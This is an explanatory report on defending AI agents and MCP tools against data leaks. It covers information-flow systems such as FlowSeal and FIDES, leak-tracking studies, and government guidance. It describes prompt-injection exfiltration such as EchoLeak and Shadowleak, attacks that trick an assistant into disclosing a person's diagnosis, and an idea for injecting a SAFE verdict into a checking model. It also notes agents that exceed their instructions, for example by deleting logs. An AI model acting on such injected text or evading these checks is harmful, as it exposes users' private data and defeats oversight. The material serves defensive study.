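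EchoLeak and SalesBleed show that a company has to build such a block carefully. Data can still leak through an approved service that forwards requests, or through an approved domain that somebody else registers after it expires. The block also has to cover DNS lookups and automatic image loading, as well as the web requests an agent makes deliberately. Search tools need the same attention, because a maliciously trained model can hide a user's stored data inside requests that look like ordinary searches, as Zhang and Pei (2026) showed in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*.

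A company's firewall can't enforce the list if the agent runs on somebody else's computers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes Shadowleak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it had access to a user's Gmail account. A crafted email directed the agent to find sensitive messages and send them to the attacker. The request came from the AI service, so the company's browser and computer records might not show it. For hosted agents like this one, the provider has to offer the control.

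Restricting an agent to approved websites makes it less useful. If a purchasing agent compares prices from 40 suppliers but the company has approved only 25 of their websites, the agent will miss the other 15, possibly including the cheapest, until an administrator approves them. A research assistant that follows links to unfamiliar sites all day would be unable to do most of its job.

A company can limit this drawback by dividing the work between two agents. One reads private files and can't reach the internet, while the other browses the web and has no private data. The company then has to control what passes between them, since a search request from the first agent to the second could include private data.

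Copilot's restriction on web searches is milder than a complete block. When a prompt contains a card number, Copilot answers from the company's own data without searching the web, but other prompts can still use web search. This preserves much more useful work, though it again depends on recognizing sensitive data. If the employee leaves out the card number and types only the summary of Ines Moreau's complaint, a rule for card numbers will not stop Copilot from using the summary in a web search.

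## FlowSeal: tracking where data came from

A summary of Ines Moreau's complaint can get past a rule that looks for card numbers because the agent has changed the words. Information-flow control avoids this problem by labelling data and passing the label on to anything made from it. The rules for a private file therefore also cover a summary of it, however little of the original wording is left.

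Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to personal assistants in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. Their system, FlowSeal, is software that runs outside the model and checks each tool call, much like a gateway.

FlowSeal's running example uses fictional people. Jane's assistant holds medical records that show Mark's mental health diagnosis. Emily, Mark's ex-wife, is not allowed to see them. She creates a shared page in Notion, an online workspace, and asks Jane's assistant to fill in its section with professional notes.

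### A request that doesn't look like one

Many privacy defences are instructions to the model. One of the strictest in the study, SPR-D2, tells the agent to check who sent a request for information, then ask the data's owner for consent, and then wait for a reply from the owner's own account. An automated search produced these instructions by attacking earlier versions and fixing them. Against attacks from the same search, an agent with these instructions leaked 1.9% to 3% of the sensitive items.

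The procedure starts only if the agent recognises a request for information, but Emily seems to be asking for help with a document. In one recorded run, the model reasoned that the task "doesn't seem to require the consent state machine" and wrote Mark's diagnosis into the page.

Shim and colleagues built two more attacks on the same weakness. In one, the attacker lists true and false statements about Mark and asks the assistant to delete the false ones. The true statements remain, so the assistant reveals private information without having to write any. In the other, an email asks the assistant to reply only "completed", while a separate page asks for the details. The assistant doesn't connect the harmless reply with the disclosure.

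The shared-page attack exposed 52.2% of the sensitive items under the SPR-D2 instructions and 31.8% under an earlier, simpler version, so the stricter wording did not help here. The model still had to decide whether the rules applied, and it based that decision on text the attacker had written.

### The rule behind the labels

Information-flow control is much older than AI agents. In 1973 Bell and LaPadula described a "no write-down" rule for computers that hold classified documents, which forbids a program that has read secret material from writing to a less secret place.

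FlowSeal uses three levels. Protected records are at the top, outside destinations are at the bottom, and the agent's working memory starts in between. Once the agent reads a protected record, its memory rises to the top level. Anything it makes from several sources takes the highest label among them. In simplified form, the rules are:

```
label(summary of A and B) = the higher of label(A) and label(B)

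text may go to a destination only if
    label(text) is no higher than label(destination)
    or a separate check finds the text unrelated to the protected records
```

Without the exception on the last line, the assistant would be nearly useless, because after reading Mark's diagnosis it could not send Emily anything, even a list of local support groups. Releasing data from a label in this way is called declassification. Shim and colleagues prove that, under these rules, text derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised destination only if the declassification check is wrong.

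### One call through the interceptor

The part of FlowSeal that enforces the rules is an interceptor, a program that handles every tool call before the tool runs. It works roughly like this:

```
when the agent reads something:
    run the tool
    note which protected records appear in the result

when the agent writes or shares something:
    if the destination is trusted, send it
    if the destination is on the blocked list, stop it
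    find the protected records this destination may not have
    if there are none, send it
    compare those records with the outgoing text
    if they are unrelated, send it
    otherwise stop it and suggest a rewrite or a consent request

when the agent requests consent:
    ask the owner of the records
    if the owner agrees, allow those records for that destination
```

Each protected record carries an ownership label that lists its owner, its category and the people who may receive it. At first the only trusted destination is the owner, Mark. Emily is neither trusted nor blocked, so her page goes to the comparison.

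A separate language model compares the outgoing text with the protected records. It does not receive Emily's messages or the agent's reasoning, and it returns one word, SAFE or BLOCKED. Because it has the records, it can in principle recognise a paraphrase, or a list from which the agent has deleted only the false entries.

In the example, the assistant never asks for Mark's consent because it treats the page as routine work. It tries to write details from three records, and the comparison blocks them. The assistant then writes a vague note about supporting a client through "standard wellness protocols", which the comparison allows. If Emily asks for general advice on supporting Mark as a co-parent, the comparison runs again and allows the reply.

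FlowSeal treats every registered record as read from the start, so in practice nearly every message to somebody like Emily needs a comparison, and the language model makes many of the important decisions.

### Less leakage, but also less permitted sharing

Shim and colleagues ran 105 scenarios three times each, mostly with the model DeepSeek-V3.2. They measured the share of sensitive items that leaked:

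| Attack | With SPR-D2 | With FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting false entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Splitting the request across two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

Across all eight sets of attacks, leakage with FlowSeal was between 0% and 3.3%. In the shared-page test, it also stayed below 2% when the researchers switched the agent to GPT-4.1-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are all old models, and a current one might detect more of the attacks without FlowSeal.

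The assistant completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FlowSeal, close to the 75.9% it completed with the best rival, the simpler set of instructions that leaked 31.8% in the shared-page attack. With SPR-D2 it completed only 44.7%, so FlowSeal did better than SPR-D2 on both privacy and usefulness.

However, those harmless tasks needed no private information. In another test, the recipient had a legitimate reason to ask for a protected record, and the owner would agree if asked. With FlowSeal, the assistant shared the right information only 32.7% of the time, compared with 61% to 86% for the four rivals. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the assistant asking for consent less often. But it made only about a quarter fewer consent requests than assistants using the three SPR defences, and its success rate was about half theirs, so something probably also went wrong after it asked. This would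 be a serious problem for a doctor's office that uses an assistant to pass records to specialists.

The researchers also removed parts of FlowSeal to find out what each contributed in the shared-page attack:

| Version of FlowSeal | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Without its instructions to the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| Without the interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
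| Comparison replaced by "always block" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Comparison replaced by "always allow" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

FlowSeal's protection depends on both the interceptor and the language model inside it. The labels alone could either block every task or let out about a quarter of the sensitive items. Leakage also rose from 0.5% to 8.8% without the instructions to the agent, although Shim and colleagues describe these as not critical to security because the interceptor still checks every write.

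The extra checks raised the cost of a run from about 9 cents to 11 cents and made runs take 37% longer, mostly because the agent had to rewrite blocked messages.

A smaller trial used real Gmail and Notion accounts over MCP, filled with invented data. The researchers added FlowSeal at the point where the client sends its tool calls, so neither service had to change. In the attack based on deleting false entries, leakage was 34.7% with PrivacyChecker, a defence that advises the agent but cannot block a call, and 0% with FlowSeal. The trial counted a leak only if a sensitive fact appeared word for word. Since the main weakness of FlowSeal's comparison is paraphrase, 0% may be too optimistic.

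### What FlowSeal takes for granted

FlowSeal assumes that tools behave as described. It would not have detected `postmark-mcp`, which added the hidden recipient after the tool call had left the agent.

FlowSeal also depends on labels. The owner can register sensitive records by hand, or software can infer ownership from email senders and file permissions. In one failed test, the assistant released a health detail that nobody had registered. Purview has a similar gap with unlabelled files. Tools need to be classified too, because the interceptor lets any tool run freely if it isn't on the lists for reading, writing or sharing. An unlisted shell command could send a file out unchecked.

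The study does not cover prompt injection. Shim and colleagues argue that other defences can handle it, citing OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol fails a sixth as often as a model from four months earlier. But an attacker who can retry needs only one failure. The interceptor should still check what a hijacked agent tries to write, though the study did not test this.

An injection could also target the model that makes the comparison. That model reads the outgoing text, though it never reads Emily's messages directly. An attacker who can get the assistant to copy a sentence into that text could use it to instruct the model to answer SAFE.

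### CaMeL and FIDES, the designs from 2025

Two earlier systems used information-flow control mainly against prompt injection. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, uses one model to plan the task from the user's request and another to read untrusted text. The planning model does not see that text, and the model that reads it cannot call tools. CaMeL also restricts which data may go into a tool's arguments, so a private file cannot be sent unnoticed to an address from a hostile email.

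Microsoft researchers introduced FIDES the same year in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which shows whether its source is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which shows who may receive it. Tracking the GitHub leak requires both labels, because a stranger's text caused the leak and the leaked data was private.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports. A stranger's report contains instructions to publish a file of passwords. FIDES labels the report "untrusted" when the agent reads it. If the model follows the instructions and opens the password file, FIDES labels the contents "private". The tool for posting comments accepts only public data, so ordinary software blocks the post or asks the user to approve it.

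Labels can also name individual readers. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex's agent reads an email from Priya with early sales figures, then one from Marco, who is not supposed to know them. Only people who could read both emails may receive a reply based on both:

```
{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}
```

Marco is not in the result, so the agent cannot answer him without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on the original email, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply automatically. This example involves no attacker, and the model does not have to notice that the figures are sensitive.

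According to Microsoft, FIDES uses software outside the language model to check the labels before each call. With suitable labels, it should stop Jane's assistant from writing to Emily's page without approval, whatever reason Emily gives. Shim and colleagues disagree. They say that FIDES leaves all its enforcement to the model and so would fail against their attacks, but they did not test it.

It would also stop the harmless reply about support groups if the assistant had already read Mark's diagnosis. This problem is called label creep: as an agent reads more, its context collects more restrictions, until the agent can send almost nothing without asking. FIDES can reduce label creep by hiding a document from the main model and letting a separate model without tools extract what is needed. FlowSeal reduces it with the comparison, which permits more harmless messages but can make mistakes.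 A company that cannot tolerate a leak would probably prefer FIDES despite its extra interruptions.

### Influence that leaves no copied text

A tracker has to know that one piece of data led to another, which is hard when a language model sits between them. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe three ways that outside text can affect a later action:

- **Rewriting:** the agent paraphrases a patient's medical history in a report, and no sentence from the original survives.
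- **Influence on a decision:** a poisoned search result makes the agent choose a different tool, but none of the result's text appears in the tool call.
- **Memory:** the agent saves a confidential sales forecast and uses it in a report days later, after the labels from the first session have disappeared.

The NeuroTaint system reconstructs these connections from an agent's log. To find rewritten text, it compares meanings as well as words. To check whether suspicious text influenced a decision, it replaces that text with something neutral and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. It stores labels alongside saved notes so that the labels persist between sessions.

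Cai and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios for 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, outside data reached or influenced a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of those 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200. A simpler tracker based on FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms, which is about as accurate as random guessing. It mostly looked for a path from a tool that reads outside data to a tool that acts, and many harmless tasks follow the same path.

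This is weaker evidence against FIDES than it seems. The FIDES-based tracker flagged nothing in four frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may reflect a poor fit with their tools. The test also checked whether particular data had influenced an action, while the FIDES in Microsoft's software restricts everything the agent does after reading untrusted text. It would block a forbidden tool in that session regardless of why the model chose it. Memory remains a gap for any system that does not save its labels.

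NeuroTaint examines a log after the agent has finished, so it can explain a leak but not prevent one. Better models prevent some leaks by refusing to act. When Cai and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with Claude Opus 4.6, the share of intended flows that NeuroTaint found fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. They attribute the drop partly to attacks that never reached the final action, though more than half still did.

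### Sending the card number along with the date

Agents also share too much data when nobody is attacking them. In an example from *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a user asks the agent Pokee to email an auditor the payment date from a transaction record. The file-reading tool returns the whole record, and Pokee passes on the card number and security code too.

AgentRaft finds such cases automatically. It works out which tools can pass data to each other, writes realistic requests that use them in sequence, and compares what the agent sent with what the user asked it to share. Three language models then vote on whether each extra item was necessary for the task. Human reviewers confirmed 92.5% of its findings on four test agents.

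Lin and colleagues then tested five existing agents, including Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw, with the same underlying model. The agents shared more data than they needed to in 759 of 2,337 runs, or 32.5%. In those runs, about 80% of the data fields they sent were unnecessary.

The share of ordinary tasks that leak data this way is probably lower than a third. AgentRaft's test requests were written to move private data to an outsider, which many everyday tasks never do, and another model might leak less. But the requests were harmless and the users wanted something sent, so a filter for hostile instructions would have found nothing to block.

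Labels on whole files would not solve this problem either. If the transaction record has one label and the user approves the auditor as a recipient, the auditor may receive both the date and the card number. FlowSeal's consent rule also approves whole records for a destination, so the company would need to register the date and the card number as separate records. Microsoft also wants finer labels, since a single tool result often mixes data from several sources.

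### Products that enforce labels

Some software from Microsoft and GitHub already enforces labels, but all of it was experimental or in preview when the companies described it:

| Product | What it enforces | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Trust and confidentiality, through FIDES | Experimental in May 2026; developers must switch it on |
| GitHub Copilot's command-line tool | Trust and confidentiality for selected GitHub tools | Experimental; users must switch it on |
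| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Trust only | Public preview from June 2026; on by default for public repositories |

Agent Framework comes closest to enforcing confidentiality in the way this research proposes. Its weak point is that if a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats the tool's data as trusted and public, the most permissive default. Microsoft has asked developers whether a stricter default would suit them.

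GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents that do routine repository jobs. GitHub (2026) says the agents have read-only permissions by default and work in a sandbox behind a firewall. The service also gives each comment, bug report or code change a trust level, based on its author's relationship to the project and whether a maintainer has accepted it. According to GitHub's documentation, a gateway removes anything below the required level before the model reads it. On public repositories, the default setting hides most outsiders' comments and bug reports, so an attack like the GitHub leak would usually fail at its first step.

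According to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, the same service tracks which data came from private repositories but does not yet use its labels to stop that data from going to the wrong place. A project that wants an agent to answer newcomers' bug reports also has to lower the trust level, which lets text from strangers reach the agent.

MCP has no common format for these labels. GitHub and OpenAI wrote a proposal for marking trust and sensitivity, but it was still a draft in March (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Even an agreed format would not make labels reliable, because a malicious server could mislabel its data. The client or gateway has to decide which servers' labels to trust and then enforce them.

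Microsoft has released an experimental open-source gateway that adds labels when a server sends none. In *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, Ntousakis presents another such gateway, SAMOS. To use Microsoft's gateway, someone has to describe each tool's output, write a function that labels the results, and choose or write a policy. This could take a company a long time, since the four test agents in the AgentRaft study had 233 tool functions between them. In *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026), Shukla, Bellov and colleagues propose a scanner that reads an application's code and can suggest labels. People would still need to review the suggestions, because a wrong one could leave private data unprotected.

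## The NSA's guidance of May 2026 and the route to standard practice

Writing labels, gateway rules and allowlists takes time, and few companies will do it without a reason. In May 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems, published a 17-page information sheet on MCP security. In its press release of 20 May, the NSA (2026) advised organisations adopting the protocol to proceed with caution.

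The sheet is advisory and sets no deadline or penalty. The NSA issued it as part of its work for national security systems, the Department of War and defence contractors, but lets anyone else use it. It carries a disclaimer that the contents are provided "as is".

### Adoption ahead of the security model

The NSA says MCP spread faster than its security model developed. The agency compares MCP to early web protocols, whose flexible designs also left a lot to developers.

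The clearest example is access control, which MCP does not require. Many servers don't check callers' identities, and those that do often give every caller the same permissions, so an agent that only needs to read records may also be able to delete them. Bearer tokens add to the problem because they work for whoever holds them. A thief can use a stolen token until it expires or someone revokes it, and MCP recommends expiry but does not require it.

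Many servers log nothing, or only minimal operating data, which makes it hard to reconstruct a leak. The NSA also objects that servers can change after approval without fresh consent, as in the WhatsApp demonstration.

Some of the agency's examples involve carelessness. A developer might set up a weather server with no restrictions, and a colleague might later extend it to look up the people or equipment at a location. The server then holds sensitive data without restrictions, though nobody decided that it should. Another example involves MCP software that finds a tool by searching for its name in public registries or local folders. An attacker can publish a tool under the same name as a genuine one, and the software may load the wrong copy.

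The sheet cites the November 2025 revision of MCP, and the July 2026 revision has made parts of the sheet outdated. For example, the NSA warned that attackers could hijack sessions, but the protocol no longer has session IDs to steal. The main complaints still hold, because authorization remains optional and a host does not have to ask for approval again after a server changes.

### What the NSA recommends

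The agency says companies can carry out most of its recommendations with standard software. It wants them to start by separating tools by the data they handle. A weather tool can share an environment with other tools for public data, while a tool that reads health records needs its own environment and explicit access controls. This separation is difficult to apply in cases like the GitHub leak, where a single server had access to both private and public repositories. The company would have had to run the server twice, with different permissions, to separate the two.

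For private data, the NSA prefers a local server. GitHub gave companies with strict requirements the opposite advice, to approve only remote servers, because Visual Studio Code checked local ones by name alone. A local server keeps data off third-party computers but may run third-party code on the company's own, so the NSA's preference makes sense only together with its advice on sandboxing. The NSA says the operating system should confine each tool, using features such as AppContainers on Windows or SELinux on Linux, and block access to files and networks the tool doesn't need.

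The agency recommends proxy or DLP software for outgoing traffic, which should permit only particular web addresses and access methods. Limiting the method lets an agent fetch pages from a site but not upload files to it. A fetch request can still leak data, as in EchoLeak, which carried data out in the address of an image that the application fetched.

Servers should also check every argument of each call against a schema, an expected range and a maximum size. The NSA describes a calculator tool that receives a harmless sum, which would pass these checks, along with a manipulated "context" argument that makes the tool read or write files.

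### Signing messages, and why gateways complicate it

The NSA wants sensitive messages to carry a signature, an expiry time and protection against replay, in which an attacker captures a valid message and sends it again. Suppose an agent asks a server to pay an invoice of €400. Without replay protection, a second copy of the request could trigger a second payment. A server could apply a check like this:

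```
accept a message only if
    its signature is valid
    its expiry time has not passed
    no earlier message had the same ID
```

If messages expire after 60 seconds, the server has to remember each ID for only 60 seconds.

TLS encryption already makes it hard to capture or alter a message in transit. A signature adds most when a gateway or other intermediary decrypts the traffic to inspect it. An attacker who controlled the gateway could change the payee, and the signature would expose the change. But the signature check would also fail if an uncompromised gateway removed a card number from the call. A company that wants both signing and a gateway that edits messages has to give the gateway its own key, so the server again has to trust the gateway. The NSA does not discuss this conflict.

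None of this helps if the agent has been misled, because its software will still sign harmful requests.

### Logs, inventories and network scans

The agency recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, plus a hash of the result where feasible. The hash lets an investigator confirm later that a saved result is the original, without the log having to contain the result. But the parameters may include the private data that the company is trying to protect, so the log needs protection too.

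Companies should also keep an inventory of their MCP servers, with version numbers and known flaws, and scan their networks for unapproved servers. Servers may change ports, so the NSA advises repeating the scans and comparing the results. It names four tools for this, including MCP Scanner.

Network scans have a large blind spot, though, because local servers that communicate through standard input and output do not listen on a network port. To find these servers, a company has to search the configuration files on its developers' machines.

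The NSA also tells companies to choose projects that still have maintainers, because many popular servers have none. Some of these abandoned servers work with file systems, development tools or web browsers. Version pinning won't help much with them, since they have no newer, safer release to move to.

### Caution about MCP-aware proxies

The NSA is much less confident about security products made specifically for MCP. It wants companies to inspect each tool's output before passing it to the next tool, which is a job for a gateway, but it says MCP-aware security proxies "remain limited and are still maturing". It says these proxies may offer partial protection and that companies should use them with caution, especially for sensitive data.

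The agency names no product and reports no test, so its judgement is general. It also came before AWS added text classifiers to its gateway in June and before the July revision put tool names in request headers. But the published evidence, such as the limited coverage in the *MCP-DPT* comparison, mostly supports it.

The caution is awkward for hospitals and banks, where both the benefit of inspecting calls and the harm from a faulty inspection tool are greatest. They can still use a gateway as an extra layer, but they probably should not give an agent wider permissions on the assumption that the gateway will catch its mistakes.

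### The allied agencies' stricter line

On 30 April, three weeks before the MCP sheet, cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released joint guidance on AI agents in general, according to the NSA (2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), led by the Australian agency ASD's ACSC, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

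The NSA co-wrote that advice, but its own sheet later explained how to separate tools that handle health records and national security information. Perhaps the agency assumed that some organisations would go ahead anyway. A hospital deciding whether to let an agent handle patient records would find advice against it in the first document and precautions for doing it in the second.

The joint guidance is more specific than the MCP sheet in several places. It recommends an allowlist of tools and their versions, which would have kept a company on a reviewed release of `postmark-mcp`. It also recommends checking permissions at every call. In one of its scenarios, a customer support agent receives broad access at start-up and keeps using it without further checks, so an attacker who takes over a minor scheduling component can use the agent's account-management functions.

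The guidance also warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so they can end up using a mediocre or malicious tool because its description is flattering. Such a description need not contain hostile instructions, so a scanner that searches for them would probably miss it. The agencies recommend a standard format without persuasive language.

Other recommendations lack detail. The agencies call for data-loss prevention "specifically tuned to AI agent behaviours" but do not explain what that involves. They also list network egress among the actions that may need human approval. An agent that contacts outside services all day would then generate so many requests that people would soon approve them without reading them.

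The agencies write that security tools for agents have gaps and that the relevant standards are immature. The results of existing evaluations can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real use, so the agencies consider it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. In July, ASD (2026), the Australian directorate behind the guidance, repeated much of the joint advice, including minimal permissions, logging, human approval, adversarial testing and checks on third-party tools.

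### Industry lists and NIST's unfinished work

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its rankings of common software flaws, has a top ten for MCP. Most entries match the NSA's concerns, including tool poisoning, weak authentication and missing logs. Two entries focus more on problems inside a company. The first is "shadow" servers, which staff set up without approval, often with default passwords. The second is over-sharing, where private data from one task stays in a context that another task or user can reach. The list is in beta, and OWASP is collecting feedback on it.

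The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group under the standards body OASIS, has also published a paper on MCP security. The NSA cites it as raising closely related concerns about permission scope, trust boundaries and agent misuse.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has several projects on agents, but none has yet produced a finished standard for them. In January 2026 NIST published a request for comments on agent security, due by 9 March (Federal Register, 2026). It also started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose priorities include industry-led standards, according to ExecutiveGov. The law firm Pillsbury sees this work as a sign of growing federal attention to agents' identities and security controls. In October NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on how agents should identify themselves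 and obtain permission.

The project most likely to lead to binding rules is a set of "overlays" to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. US federal agencies have to protect their systems with controls from that catalogue, and an overlay selects and adapts controls for one type of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists planned overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. (An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence".)

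NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) plans five volumes, all to be final in 2027, with the one on agents last. The first two drafts were due by June 2026, but on 20 October the project's page still had only a January outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast.

NIST, the NSA and CISA (the US civilian cyber security agency) released a different federal document faster. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten practices for handling agents that exceed their instructions, including monitoring, keeping evidence and notifying the government. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes the practices as voluntary.

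They are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that use such agents. The central definition covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take, so it leaves out most of the leaks that MCP security tools try to prevent. For example, it would cover an agent that deletes its own logs unprompted, if the action were serious enough, but not one that sends out private files because of a prompt injection.

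### What is already compulsory

All of the guidance above is voluntary. It can still matter, but companies are free to disregard it. Technical standards, too, normally bind a company only if a law or a contract requires it to follow them. New Business, a British business site, points companies to one such standard, ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI systems, including agents.

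Older laws already impose some of the same requirements. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires security appropriate to the risk for personal data. Rules under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, require organisations with electronic patient records to log and examine activity in the systems that hold them. Both laws apply whether a person or an agent opens the record. Neither specifies a scanner or an MCP gateway, so a company can comply in other ways.

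Counts of servers and products, such as Aleinikov's count of servers that enforce OAuth, give only a rough idea of how far the controls have spread, because they don't measure what share of companies use the controls. Such a count can make a careful company look bad because of one open test server, and it misses any company that keeps all its servers behind a firewall, however careless that company is.

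### Five ways a control could become routine

| Route | Who has to act | What has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol requirement | MCP's maintainers | Stricter OAuth rules in July 2026, but authorization is still optional |
| Client default | Makers of host applications | GitHub's filter on outsiders' text, on by default for public repositories |
| Administrator policy | Companies' IT and security staff | Gateway rules at AWS, label rules in Purview, allowlists in Visual Studio Code |
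| Buyer's demand | Purchasing departments and governments | Allied advice on component lists; NIST's planned overlays |
| Liability | Courts, regulators and people who suffer harm | Law firms telling clients to keep records |

A protocol requirement would reach the most software, but it works best for behaviour that outsiders can test. Anyone can connect to a remote server and see whether it requires a token, so MCP's maintainers could make authorization compulsory and others could check compliance. A rule requiring hosts to ask the user again after a change would be harder to check, because a server cannot detect whether a person clicked "allow". The maintainers leave such matters to developers, although they warn in their specification that MCP can create "arbitrary data access and code execution paths", as TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* notes.

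Client defaults could change behaviour faster, because a few companies make the most popular host applications. They would also protect people who have no security team. The allied agencies want uncertain agents to stop and ask a person, but current defaults are often more permissive. In November 2025, Visual Studio Code's allowlist policy defaulted to "Allow all", and Microsoft's Agent Framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. Host makers have an obvious reason to avoid strict defaults, which interrupt people who are doing nothing wrong. Comparing hashes of tool definitions would be a good place to start, because it interrupts users only when a definition has changed.

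Administrator policy is the route with the most products available now, and most of the NSA's recommendations rely on it. It suits large companies that already manage their employees' software. It does little about shadow servers, and a small firm may have nobody to write the rules.

Buyers can insist on controls before they sign a contract. The allied agencies suggest that buyers of agent systems consult CISA's guidance on software bills of materials, which list a program's components. If dependencies keep changing, as in Corelight's test, a list from the day of purchase would soon be wrong. A buyer would need a new list for every release, and a server that cannot change its components between releases. Buyers could also ask for a detector's recall and false-positive rate, which vendors do not always publish.

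Liability is the slowest route because it usually begins after somebody has suffered harm. Law firms are already preparing clients for it. Reed Smith has published a summary of the NSA's warning. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects compliance demands to rise and advises companies to build "defensible records" of how they reduced risk.

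Courts could use official guidance to judge companies in such disputes, even though it was voluntary. A customer whose data leaked might argue that a careful company would have logged its agents' calls, as several governments had recommended. The company could answer that the allied guidance recommends more than 100 practices without ranking them, and that hardly anyone follows them all. A shorter list, with evidence of how much each control reduces leaks, would give courts and companies a clearer standard.

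Records may not show who was at fault, either. In one of the allied agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a purchasing agent's excessive permissions to change contracts and approve payments. In the audit log, this looks like a trusted agent doing its normal work. To defend itself, the company would also need a record of which tool or document prompted each action, and an ordinary log of tool calls does not include that information.
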